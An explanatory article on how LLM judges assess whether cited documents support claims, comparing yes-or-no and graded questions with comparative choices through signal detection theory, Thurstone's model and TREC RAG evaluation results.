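# Comparative and absolute questions for LLM judges: picking the best-supporting document or asking whether one document supports a claim

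## What a judge is asked when it checks whether a document supports a claim

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess a text, a citation or another model's output. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes judging as a function that puts the item into a prompt template and takes the model's continuation as the evaluation, which can be a score, a label, a choice or a sentence.

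One common job for an LLM judge is checking citations, which means deciding whether a cited document supports the claim a human or machine writer has made. The judge can be asked an absolute question, where it sees one document and gives a verdict or grade on that document alone. It can also be asked to compare two or more documents, for instance by picking the one that best supports the claim. The same model can be more accurate on one type of question than the other, even with the same claims and documents.

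### What support means

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) presents a widely used test in a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The paper's running example is a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his album "Wonderwall Music" (November 1968). The passage supports the claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although it never mentions his age, because a reader can calculate it from the two dates.

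The judge is asked whether the document supports the claim, not whether the claim is true, so a mistaken document can support a false claim. The test is strict. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to accept an output only if the source backed all of it, so one altered detail was enough for a no. The claim also has to make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" can't be judged until someone specifies who he was and when. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research questions, a software bug turned about 11% of the claims into bare reference fragments, and the judge, with no claim to assess, defaulted to "does not support".

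A cited source can exist and be relevant to a claim without supporting it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in research reports written by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but only 39–77% of the citations passed the factual check. A cited paper may even contradict the claim. *MagTrace* (2026), which tracks findings about magnetic materials, had a model answer from memory and cite papers. Of the 122 citations whose abstracts the judge could read, 21 contradicted the claim.

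### Why people automate the check

Human checking is slow. Rashkin and colleagues gave every item to five trained annotators, who by the end of the project still needed an average of 73 seconds for an answer in a conversation and 264 seconds for a news summary. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a price of about $1 per example. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran an automatic pipeline over 58,000 pairs of medical statements and sources. At 73 seconds per pair, checking every pair once by hand would take about 1,180 hours, and checking each five times would take nearly 5,900. In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

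When citation checking is automated, the results depend on the judge. *OpenBioRQ* had two judges from different model families check the same set of roughly 4,700 citations. One marked 15.9% of them as not supporting the claim, and the other marked 10.6%.

### One claim and three passages

The following example is invented, and it will serve for the rest of the discussion.

Claim: After the bus lane opened, the average trip from Eastgate to the station became six minutes shorter.

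- Passage A: "Buses from Eastgate took 21 minutes on average to reach the station in the year before the bus lane opened, and 15 minutes in the year after."
- Passage B: "The Eastgate bus lane opened in March. The council built it to make trips to the station faster and more reliable."
- Passage C: "The average trip from Eastgate to the station took 21 minutes before the bus lane opened. It still takes 21 minutes."

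Passage A supports the claim, though checking this again requires a subtraction. Passage B matches the claim's subject and mood but gives no trip times, which makes it a hard negative, meaning a document on the same subject as the claim that does not support it. Passage C contradicts the claim. The three cases follow Yue and colleagues, who label references as attributable, extrapolatory (the reference has too little information to settle the matter) or contradictory.

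There are five common ways to ask a judge about these passages.

| Prompt | Wording | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | "Does this passage support the claim? Answer yes or no." (One passage per prompt.) | A yes, B no, C no |
| Graded | "How far does this passage support the claim: fully, partly or not at all?" (One passage per prompt.) | A fully, B and C not at all |
| Pairwise | "Which passage supports the claim better, A or B?" | A |
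| Selection | "Which one of passages A, B and C best supports the claim?" | A |
| Listwise | "Put passages A, B and C in order, from strongest support to weakest." | A first |

The yes-or-no and graded prompts are absolute questions, and the other three are comparative. Graded prompts often use a Likert scale, a short ordered scale (such as 1 to 5) whose steps need not be equally spaced.

A yes-or-no answer does not distinguish a document that contradicts a claim from one that merely fails to support it. Passages B and C both get a "no", although C reports the opposite of the claim. The fact check of Onweller and colleagues likewise gives a 0 whether the page contradicts the claim, omits it or leaves the judge uncertain. More grades do not necessarily help. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation exercise that the US standards institute NIST organises, uses the grades full, partial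 and no support. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the current procedure, in which a human assessor or an LLM judge sees one sentence of an answer and the first document it cites. The grades record how much of the sentence the document supports, so a contradiction has no label of its own. A lenient judge might even give passages B and C partial support, because both confirm that the bus lane opened.

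Absolute questions also cannot rank two passages that get the same answer. If a second passage gave the same trip times, but in a confusing table, both would get a "yes", and someone choosing between them would still not know which was better to cite.

A comparative question separates the two passages, but only shows which one supports the claim better. If the judge's internal estimates of support were 0.9 for passage A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, it would pick A in response to a selection prompt. It would also pick A if the estimates were 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01. If passage A were removed, the judge would have to pick B or C, though both are wrong, and its reply would look the same as a reply to a well-supported claim. A listwise prompt has the same limitation because it produces an order without showing where passages stop supporting the claim. It also forces the judge to rank B against C, although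 the "according to" test defines no order between them because neither passes.

Judges pick winners even when they score the answers nearly the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models score answers separately on a ten-point scale and also choose between them in pairs. The separate scores differed by only 0.19 points on average for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both models still named winners when comparing pairs, but on many of the questions with nearly equal scores, the winner often changed when the researchers asked again.

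A judge can report that no document supports the claim only if it is asked an absolute question or given an option to say so. Gu and colleagues describe pairwise prompts with a third option for a tie, and others with four options, which split ties into "both good" and "both bad". The equivalent in a selection prompt is a "none" option. This option puts an absolute question inside a comparative prompt, so it raises the problem that every absolute question has, which is how much evidence the judge should require before it accepts a document (its threshold).

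### Measures of accuracy

The two basic measures for yes-or-no questions are recall, the share of supported claims to which the judge answers yes, and specificity, the share of unsupported claims to which it answers no. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports both for an automatic checker on 208 items from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. Recall was 0.898 and specificity 0.535, so the checker passed about 90% of the good citations but also 46.5% of the bad ones. The prompt was chosen for high recall, on the grounds that throwing out a genuine citation is worse than an extra review. Someone screening medical advice might well prefer high specificity.

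When the judge has to pick a document, the natural measure is hit@1, the share of claims for which its first choice supports the claim. When each claim has exactly one supporting document, hit@1 is also called recall@1, which is different from the recall of a yes-or-no judge.

Kendall's τ is a rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both orderings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If an assessor ranks three passages A, B, C and the judge ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. Upadhyay and colleagues use τ to test whether an LLM judge ranks systems in the same order as human assessors do. A judge that scored every system too high by the same amount would still get a perfect τ, so a high value is weak evidence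 that the judge assessed any single citation correctly.

Chance-corrected agreement accounts for how often two raters would agree by luck. Cohen's κ is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose humans find 90 of 100 citations supported, and a judge answers yes to all 100. They agree 90% of the time, but *p*ₑ is also 0.9, so κ is 0. The SciFact checker had a κ of 0.463. Human raters can also score badly on this kind of measure. When Rashkin and colleagues compared their annotators with experts on whether news summaries were understandable on their own, the two groups agreed 60% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to κ, was −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

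### Comparing the two questions fairly

Comparing percentage scores on a yes-or-no test and a selection test is close to meaningless, because guessing produces a different score on each. Guessing at random scores about 50% on a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and about 20% on a choice among five documents with one right answer. One rough correction is to subtract the guessing rate from the judge's score and divide by the difference between a perfect score and the guessing rate. A judge with 70% on the yes-or-no test then gets (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4, while a judge with 60% on the five-way choice gets (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5, so the second judge did better relative to guessing.

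The guessing rate matters even for a single kind of question. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models whether references were real, not whether they supported a claim, using 50 valid and 50 invalid references. The best model scored 56%, while a program that rejected every reference would have scored 50%. The model flagged all 50 invalid references but also rejected 88% of the valid ones.

Even after correcting for guessing, the two tests measure different things. A checker with the SciFact figures above would be right about 72% of the time on balanced yes-or-no items. Given five documents, only one of which supports the claim, it would usually say yes to the right one, but it would also say yes to an average of 1.9 of the other four. Anyone who needed one document to cite would be left with nearly three candidates on average and no way to choose between them.

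A fair test therefore uses both questions to make the same decision. If the decision is which document to cite, the judge scores each document separately and the experimenter takes the one with the highest score. The experimenter then compares the hit@1 of this method with the hit@1 of the same judge picking directly from the same set. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) does this for pairs of model answers. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 5, the higher rating wins, and the result is checked against the same human labels as a direct choice would be.

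Scoring a judge's choices requires a rule for ties. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives one point for the right winner, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong winner. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) also counts a tie as half. With more than two documents, the same rule gives 1/*k* of a point when the right document is one of *k* tied for the top score, which is the expected score from breaking the tie at random.

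The results also depend on how the experimenter reads the scores. A language model assigns a probability to every possible grade, and most people use only the most likely one. Wang and colleagues also tried the average grade, weighted by those probabilities, which rarely produces a tie. They tested GPT-4o on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of better and worse answers, without asking it to reason in writing first. When they used the most likely output, GPT-4o picked the better answer 84.0% of the time by scoring the answers separately and 89.7% by choosing between them directly. When they used the average, it did so 88.0% and 90.5% of the time. Using the average therefore removed more than half of the apparent advantage of direct choice. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scores, where its best result was 79.3%, against 74.2% with direct choice.

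If the decision is instead whether to accept a citation at all, the comparative prompt needs a "none" option, and the test set needs claims that none of the documents supports. Without that option, a judge can get at most 70% of the decisions right when 30% of the claims have no supporting document.

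## Why choosing can beat answering yes or no

The theory behind comparative questions dates from Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. In his method, a judge looks at two samples at a time and says which is better. Judges are inconsistent about close pairs, and Thurstone used that inconsistency to work out how far apart the samples were. Two samples are much further apart if one wins 99% of the time than if it wins 55% of the time.

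In his model, each look at a sample produces an impression of its quality, which varies from one look to the next around a typical value. The judge picks whichever sample makes the better impression on that occasion. The law gives the distance between the two typical values, *S*₁ and *S*₂:

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x* · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂)

Here *x* is sample 1's share of wins, converted to standard deviations of a normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each impression varies, and *r* is the correlation between the two impressions. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the impressions vary independently and by the same amount, σ. The law then simplifies to *S*₁ − *S*₂ = √2 · *x*, with σ as the unit of distance. Thurstone thought nobody should assume equal variation without testing it.

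### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, applies the same idea to yes-or-no questions. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with an observer on a foggy street who sees a faint outline, hears footsteps, and has to decide whether anybody is coming. The observer's brain combines the clues into one number, the strength of the evidence, and the observer answers yes if the number is high enough.

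A citation judge can be described in the same way. Suppose each document gives the judge some evidence that it supports the claim. This evidence is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for documents that don't support the claim and d′, the judge's sensitivity, for documents that do. The two distributions overlap, so some hard negatives give the judge more evidence than some documents that support the claim. The judge answers yes whenever the evidence is above a cut-off *k*.

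Two rates describe the result. The hit rate *H* is the share of supporting documents that get a yes, which is the same as recall. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of non-supporting documents that get a yes, which is 1 minus specificity. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*, then *H* = Φ(d′ − *k*) and *F* = Φ(−*k*). The function z reverses Φ, so z(*H*) = d′ − *k* and z(*F*) = −*k*. Subtracting these removes the cut-off and leaves the sensitivity. Adding them gives the threshold:

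d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Substituting gives *c* = *k* − d′/2, which is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two curves. The judge is strict if *c* is positive and lenient if it is negative. (Landy measures the cut-off from the mean of the lower curve instead, so his *c* is larger by d′/2.) The SciFact checker described earlier, with its recall of 0.898 and specificity of 0.535, has d′ ≈ 1.36 and *c* ≈ −0.59.

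### The same judge on both questions

On a test with equal numbers of supporting and non-supporting documents, the yes-or-no accuracy of a judge with d′ = 1.5 depends heavily on its threshold.

| Threshold *c* | Supporting documents accepted | Non-supporting documents accepted | Yes-or-no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 96% | 60% | 68% |
| 0 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| +0.5 | 60% | 11% | 75% |
| +1 | 40% | 4% | 68% |
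| +1.5 | 23% | 1% | 61% |

If the same judge sees one supporting and one non-supporting document and must say which supports the claim, it picks the one with more evidence. The difference in evidence has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances add. The judge is therefore right with probability Φ(d′/√2), which is Thurstone's Case V solved for the share of wins. Here that is Φ(1.06), or about 86%.

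Choosing between passages requires no threshold, so the judge can't misplace one. Suppose passage A about the Eastgate buses, which supports the claim, gives the judge evidence of 1.3, while passage B, the hard negative, gives 0.2. A judge with *c* = +1 has its threshold at 1.75, so it answers no to both. When the same judge has to choose, it picks A because 1.3 is higher than 0.2.

Placing the threshold well is harder than it looks from the table, because the best place depends on how common good citations are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Landy derives the best threshold, measured from the midpoint, as ln(β)/d′, where β is the ratio of non-supporting to supporting documents, multiplied by how many times as harmful a false alarm is as a miss. If 90% of citations are good and the two mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold for this judge is about −1.46. It then accepts 76% of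 the bad citations and scores 91%, while accepting everything would score 90%. If a false alarm is instead nine times as bad as a miss, the best threshold goes back to 0. Landy reports that people tend to move their threshold in the right direction when the odds or the stakes change, but not far enough.

Part of the gap between 77% and 86% comes from the task. The choosing judge sees two documents, and it also knows that exactly one of them supports the claim. The fair test described earlier uses separate yes-or-no answers to make the same choice. The experimenter takes the document that got a yes, and a coin decides if both got the same answer. The chance of ending up with the right document is then

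*H*(1 − *F*) + ½[*HF* + (1 − *H*)(1 − *F*)] = ½(*H* + 1 − *F*)

which is exactly the yes-or-no accuracy on a balanced test. So this method finds the right document 77% of the time with the best threshold and 68% of the time with the stricter one, against 86% for choosing directly. The missing points disappear when the judge reduces its evidence to a single word.

If the experimenter could read the amounts of evidence directly and take the higher one, separate questions would also give 86%. In this model, choosing helps because it keeps the fine differences between the documents, and putting them side by side adds nothing by itself. This fits the finding of Wang and colleagues that averaging over a judge's possible grades removed more than half of GPT-4o's advantage from direct choice.

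### Why the area under the ROC curve predicts the choice

A judge's scores are enough to estimate how well it would choose between documents. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the judge's hit rate against its false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from very strict to very lenient. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a judge that can't tell supporting documents from non-supporting ones and 1 for a perfect judge. Landy proves that this area equals the accuracy of an unbiased choice between one supporting and one non-supporting document.

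For example, suppose three supporting documents have scores of 9, 6 and 4, and three non-supporting ones have scores of 7, 3 and 1. The document with a 9 outscores all three non-supporting documents, and those with a 6 and a 4 each outscore two. The supporting document therefore scores higher in 7 of the 9 possible pairs of one supporting and one non-supporting document.

Lowering the threshold traces out the curve. Each time the threshold passes a supporting document, the curve goes up by a third, and each time it passes a non-supporting one, the curve goes right by a third. Each upward step marks off a horizontal strip between the curve and the right-hand edge of the plot. The strip's width is the share of non-supporting documents that the judge would still reject at that threshold, which is also the share that this supporting document outscores. The strips have widths of 1, ⅔ and ⅔ and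 a height of ⅓ each, so the area under the curve is 7/9. This argument doesn't require the scores to follow normal curves.

The argument also applies to a judge that answers only yes or no. Its ROC curve has a single corner between its endpoints, and the area under the curve is ½(*H* + 1 − *F*), the same as with the coin-tossing method.

### Choosing among more than two documents

With *m* documents, one of which supports the claim, the judge is right if the supporting document has more evidence than every one of the others. The probability is

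*P* = ∫ φ(*x* − d′) Φ(*x*)^(*m*−1) d*x*

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and the integral runs over all values of *x*. The first factor is the probability density for the supporting document's evidence at *x*. The second is the chance that all *m* − 1 other documents fall below that point. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, tabulated the d′ that corresponds to each percentage of correct choices.

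Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, found that a single normal curve approximates the integral to within a quarter of a percentage point. For five documents, the approximation is *P* ≈ Φ((d′ − 1.022)/1.226). With d′ = 1.5, this is Φ(0.39), or about 65%. Their constants for other set sizes give the rest of this table.

| Documents in the set | Right choices when d′ = 1.5 | Right choices by guessing |
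|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 50% |
| 3 | 77% | 33% |
| 5 | 65% | 20% |
| 8 | 55% | 13% |
| 16 | 42% | 6% |
| 100 | 18% | 1% |

The same judge scores 77% on yes-or-no questions and 65% when choosing among five documents, but choosing is still the better way to find the right one of the five. Separate yes-or-no answers find it about 51% of the time with the threshold at the midpoint and ties broken at random, and no other threshold raises that above about 54%.

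Sensitivity is also a better common scale than the correction for guessing described earlier. The judge in that comparison that scored 60% on a five-way choice has a d′ of 1.33, and the one that scored 70% on yes-or-no questions has a d′ of 1.05 if its threshold was ideal. If its threshold was not ideal, its sensitivity must have been higher, but we can't tell how much higher from the test score alone.

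### Conditions for the advantage

Choosing between documents doesn't make the judge better at telling which ones support the claim. Its d′ is 1.5 throughout, and a passage that confuses it alone still confuses it next to another passage. If two documents give it equal evidence, a forced choice between them is random but looks like a real judgment, much like the unstable winners in *The Coin Flip Judge?*.

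The 86% figure also depends on a guarantee that exactly one document supports the claim, which a judge can exploit. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in animals and people who have to report where a stimulus appeared. A subject who sees well at location 1 and badly at location 2 can report location 2 whenever nothing shows up at location 1. Likewise, a judge that understands passage A but not passage B can choose B just because A doesn't support the claim, so a correct choice of B doesn't prove that the judge found any support in it.

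To fix this, they include trials with no stimulus and let the subject decline to answer. The equivalent for documents is the "none" option. In their model, each option has its own threshold. The subject picks the option whose evidence exceeds its threshold by the most, and declines if no option reaches its threshold. They show that running a separate yes-or-no model for each option doesn't work, partly because it gives no answer when two options pass at once.

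Adding a "none" option makes the judge's task much harder, because it brings back the threshold and every extra document is another chance to cross it. Suppose the judge with d′ = 1.5 sees five documents and uses the cut-off that was best for single documents (0.75). If none of the five supports the claim, all of them stay below the cut-off only 28% of the time, so the judge wrongly names a document 72% of the time. To answer "none" correctly 77% of the time, it needs a cut-off of about 1.64. With that cut-off, it picks a supporting document that is in the set only about 42% of the time, down from 65% without the option.

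The calculation also assumes that the evidence for one document varies independently of the evidence for the other. Thurstone described two ways this can fail. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, which makes *r* positive, or an unusually good sample makes the other look worse by contrast, which makes *r* negative. He expected the contrast effect to be small for complicated things such as handwriting.

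A positive correlation helps the choosing judge because anything that raises the evidence for both documents cancels out in the difference. A loosely worded claim might do this, since almost any passage on the subject would seem to fit it. With d′ = 1.5, a two-way choice is 86% accurate when *r* = 0, 93% when *r* = 0.5, and 81% when *r* = −0.5. Correlation also limits the ROC result, which applies to pairs drawn at random from the whole test. If some claims make every document look good and others make every document look bad, a ROC curve that pools all the claims will underestimate how well the judge can choose between two documents for the same claim.

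Finally, the judge must not favour an option because of its position. Landy points out that people frequently favour one of the two intervals in forced-choice tasks, though psychologists often describe these tasks as free of bias. LLM judges also have order effects.

### Does the theory fit language models?

*Elo-Evolve* (2026), a paper on a method for aligning language models, fitted Thurstone's model to a judge's comparisons. The judge was right in 55.1% of 864 comparisons between items one quality point apart, and in 63.5% of 627 comparisons between items two points apart. The paper estimates that scoring each item separately was 4.5 times as noisy as comparing, with a full point of quality moving the score by only 0.028. An advantage for comparing fits the theory, but its size is uncertain. Because 55.1% is so close to chance, the noise in comparing could plausibly be anywhere from about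 5 to 22 quality points (the paper's estimate is 7.85), even if all 864 comparisons were independent. They covered only 288 different pairs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* gives better evidence that separate scores lose information. Two models judged descriptions of a simulated spacecraft trying to land, and both did better by comparing than by scoring. The stronger model, Flash, was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than Flash-Lite at ranking the descriptions but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring them. Flash tended to give extreme scores, with 731 descriptions getting a 9 and 274 getting a 0, so half of the pairs it scored within the same stage of training were ties, compared with 2.7% when it ranked them. When two landings were almost equally good, every method was close to chance.

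Testing signal detection theory itself requires a measure of the evidence inside the model. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) used the average log-probability that a model assigned to the words of its own answer, and checked how well this separated right answers from wrong ones. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 8,000 trivia and search questions at seven temperature settings (which control how random the output is), for 224,000 trials in total.

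If both curves are normal, plotting z(*H*) against z(*F*) gives a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation of the lower curve divided by that of the upper one, so two equally wide curves give a slope of 1. The lines were almost perfectly straight, but their slopes varied. The first analysis of these data, published in March 2026 and covering three of the models, found slopes of 0.52 to 0.84, which would mean that evidence for right answers varied more than evidence for wrong ones in every condition. The July version grouped the evidence differently and fixed a scoring error, and it found slopes of 0.78, 0.91, 1.01 and 1.18 on the trivia questions. Most of the change seems to come from the new grouping, because the slopes were already between 0.81 and 1.18 before the scoring fix. The variances are therefore often but not always unequal in these models, and either one can be larger.

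Curves of unequal width cause more trouble for yes-or-no questions than for choices, because the d′ calculated from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates then changes when the threshold moves. The two-way formula still holds with d_a in place of d′, where d_a is the distance between the curves divided by a kind of average of their widths. For the four models, Φ(d_a/√2) is within 0.6 percentage points of the measured area under the ROC curve, which ranged from 0.760 to 0.847. That supports the assumption of normal curves, but it doesn't test actual choices, because both numbers come from the same data.

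The March analysis included actual choices, with four possible answers to each question. The two instruction-tuned models chose correctly 97.5% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.3 in Hacker and Ratcliff's table. The estimates based on log-probability were only about 1.4 to 2.0. The whole difference can't be credited to choosing, because near 100% a small change in accuracy means a large change in d′, and the wrong answers weren't the same in the two tests. The log-probability estimates measured how well log-probability separated right answers from the model's own mistakes, which are by definition answers it found likely. When random wrong answers replaced those mistakes, the estimates rose to between 1.7 and 3.4.

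d′ depends on the documents as well as the judge. A judge that easily picks the supporting passage from a set of unrelated ones may have a much lower d′ against hard negatives. Cacioli's models were also small and rather old by 2026, and they answered factual questions from memory rather than reading a source.

### Thresholds in current models

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the thresholds of 44 open models, including recent ones, for deciding whether to act. A typical item describes a very dry room and asks whether using a humidifier is wise, while another asks the same about a dangerously wet room. Both items require the same knowledge, but the right answer changes. A fixed rule calculates how much the tool would help or harm, which gives every model the same scale of evidence.

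Two models with almost the same accuracy can make opposite errors. On a separate test of when to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini had 0.64, but gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have. Dong and colleagues could reliably measure the threshold for saying yes in 21 of the models they ran without step-by-step reasoning, and 18 of those were too reluctant to say yes. Size didn't explain the difference, since one release of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model was too reluctant and another release of the same model was too ready.

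Some of this reluctance was only a preference for the word "No". The researchers found this by reversing the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "No" meant going ahead. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, this preference explained nearly all of the apparent strictness. The other 12 were still too strict after the researchers accounted for it. A yes-or-no citation prompt may well trigger the same preference, so a citation checker that rejects too much could be reacting to the answer format as much as to the documents.

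Thresholds can also move while sensitivity stays roughly the same, as the theory requires if the two are separate. Dong and colleagues shifted the internal activations of four models in a direction associated with answering yes, then trained each model to imitate its shifted copy. All four became more willing to act, and none had a significant change in sensitivity, although the data for two were too noisy to rule out a moderate change. On outside tests, balanced accuracy rose by up to six points when a model had started too strict. When a model had started too lenient, balanced accuracy usually fell or barely changed, with one drop of about ten points.

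A threshold measured on one task was a poor guide to the threshold on another. Across 18 models, the correlation between thresholds on the physical questions and the tool-calling test was −0.01. Choosing an adjustment using fifty labelled examples from each new test worked much better, and did not lower accuracy in 24 of 25 combinations of model and test.

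## Graded support labels in the TREC 2024 RAG Track and later citation tests

Yes-or-no answers discard much of a judge's evidence, so many evaluations add a middle grade. The TREC 2024 RAG Track tested this on a large scale. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and then writes an answer that cites them. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o's labels with those of NIST's human assessors for 45 submissions on 36 topics.

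As in the 2025 track, each judgment covered one sentence and the first passage it cited (usually 500 to 1,000 characters), and the label was full, partial or no support. GPT-4o's prompt suggested the same "according to" test that Rashkin and colleagues used. Each prompt contained one passage, and GPT-4o replied with a label and no reasoning. The researchers also tried including several passages in a prompt and had the impression that one at a time worked better, but they give no figures.

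### GPT-4o against assessors working from scratch

For 22 of the topics, the assessors labelled 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages without seeing GPT-4o's answers. The table gives each combination of labels as a share of all pairs.

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Partial support | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
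| Full support | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

The labels matched 56% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 34%, so κ is only about 0.33.

In 83% of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessor, only one of them chose the middle label, "partial". Only 7.4% of all pairs got "full" from one and "no support" from the other. When GPT-4o answered "partial", the assessor agreed a third of the time and chose "no support" 42% of the time.

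A three-level scale has two thresholds, one for partial support and a higher one for full support. If the assessors were right, GPT-4o's sensitivity was almost the same at both, with a d′ of 1.24 for telling some support from none and 1.29 for telling full support from anything less. Its criterion was close to neutral for full support (*c* ≈ −0.02) but very lenient for partial support (*c* ≈ −0.89). GPT-4o gave a label of at least "partial" to 61% of the passages in which assessors found no support.

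### Assessors who could see the model's label

On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. The two then matched on 72% of 4,165 pairs.

The increase was largest when GPT-4o answered "partial", with assessors' agreement rising from 33% to 59%. When it answered "full", assessors still chose "no support" about 13% of the time, the same rate as before. This is what one would expect if the label made assessors more likely to agree with it in doubtful cases but not when it was plainly wrong.

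It isn't proof, because the two groups of topics differed and the second may have been easier. Seeing a label may also have helped some assessors find text they would otherwise have missed. Either way, the 72% is poor evidence of GPT-4o's accuracy, because the assessors' answers were no longer independent of its labels.

### An independent re-check

Thakur and colleagues also had another person label 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch. On the topics where assessors had worked unaided, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. On the other topics, the figures were 52% and 37%. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to human ones.

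That conclusion seems too strong to rest on one extra reader, especially a fairly lenient one who labeled half of the disputed pairs as full support. GPT-4o had given the higher label in 70% of the unaided disagreements, so a lenient reader would tend to agree with it regardless of which label was right. Even if this reader had accepted every label on which GPT-4o and the assessors agreed, the reader would have matched GPT-4o on only about 78% of the unaided pairs and the assessors on about 70%.

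The assessors did make clear mistakes, though. One answer said that Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The assessor marked the cited passage as no support, even though it says this almost word for word. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or labeled a passage as partial support when it only had a similar theme.

A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, also labelled the disputed pairs. On the unaided topics, its κ was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. Two LLM judges can evidently share labelling tendencies, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

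### What counts as partial support

"Partial support" covers a sentence with ten facts whether one of them is wrong or nine are. It is also unclear how small a match can be and still count as partial support. One answer claimed that as Swift matured she became less naive and "more discerning in her romantic choices". The cited passage quoted someone calling her "way less naive" after a breakup. GPT-4o chose "partial", which seems right under the written definition, but the assessor chose "no support".

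Evaluations also differ in how they score partial support. The TREC RAG Track gives it half a point. RAGTIME, a TREC track in which systems write reports from news in four languages, collects the same three labels but counts partial support as a failure. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) explain that a partial label doesn't show which part of the sentence lacks support. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, count a score of 0.5 as a pass.

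Applying all three rules to the unaided labels from 2024 gives very different results.

| A partial label counts as | Average score from assessors | Average score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A pass | 65% | 82% |
| Half a point | 53% | 64% |
| A failure | 41% | 46% |

GPT-4o appears to overstate support by 17 points under the first rule and by 5 points under the last. Agreement on single citations is also highest when partial support counts as a failure, with a κ of about 0.47, compared with 0.37 when it counts as a pass.

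### Newer judges

GPT-4o's results are a record of 2024. For the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues replaced it with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model.

RAGTIME used GPT-5 Mini after an error in distributing the work left 7,961 of its 25,032 citation judgments undone. Lawrie and colleagues tested the model on a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had already judged. Its recall was 0.814 and its precision, the share of its yes answers that were right, was 0.815. If half of the pairs were supported, the model's d′ was about 1.8, well above GPT-4o's 1.3, though the two were tested on different documents. When the organisers rechecked a small sample themselves, they agreed with the assessors about as well as the model did, so some of the model's apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

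In 2026, Leung and colleagues tested eight judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They started with a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. One altered claim called a Taylor series a finite sum, while the cited textbook says it is infinite. Each judge made 1,248 decisions, judging whether each of 624 sources was relevant and whether it supported the claim it was cited for.

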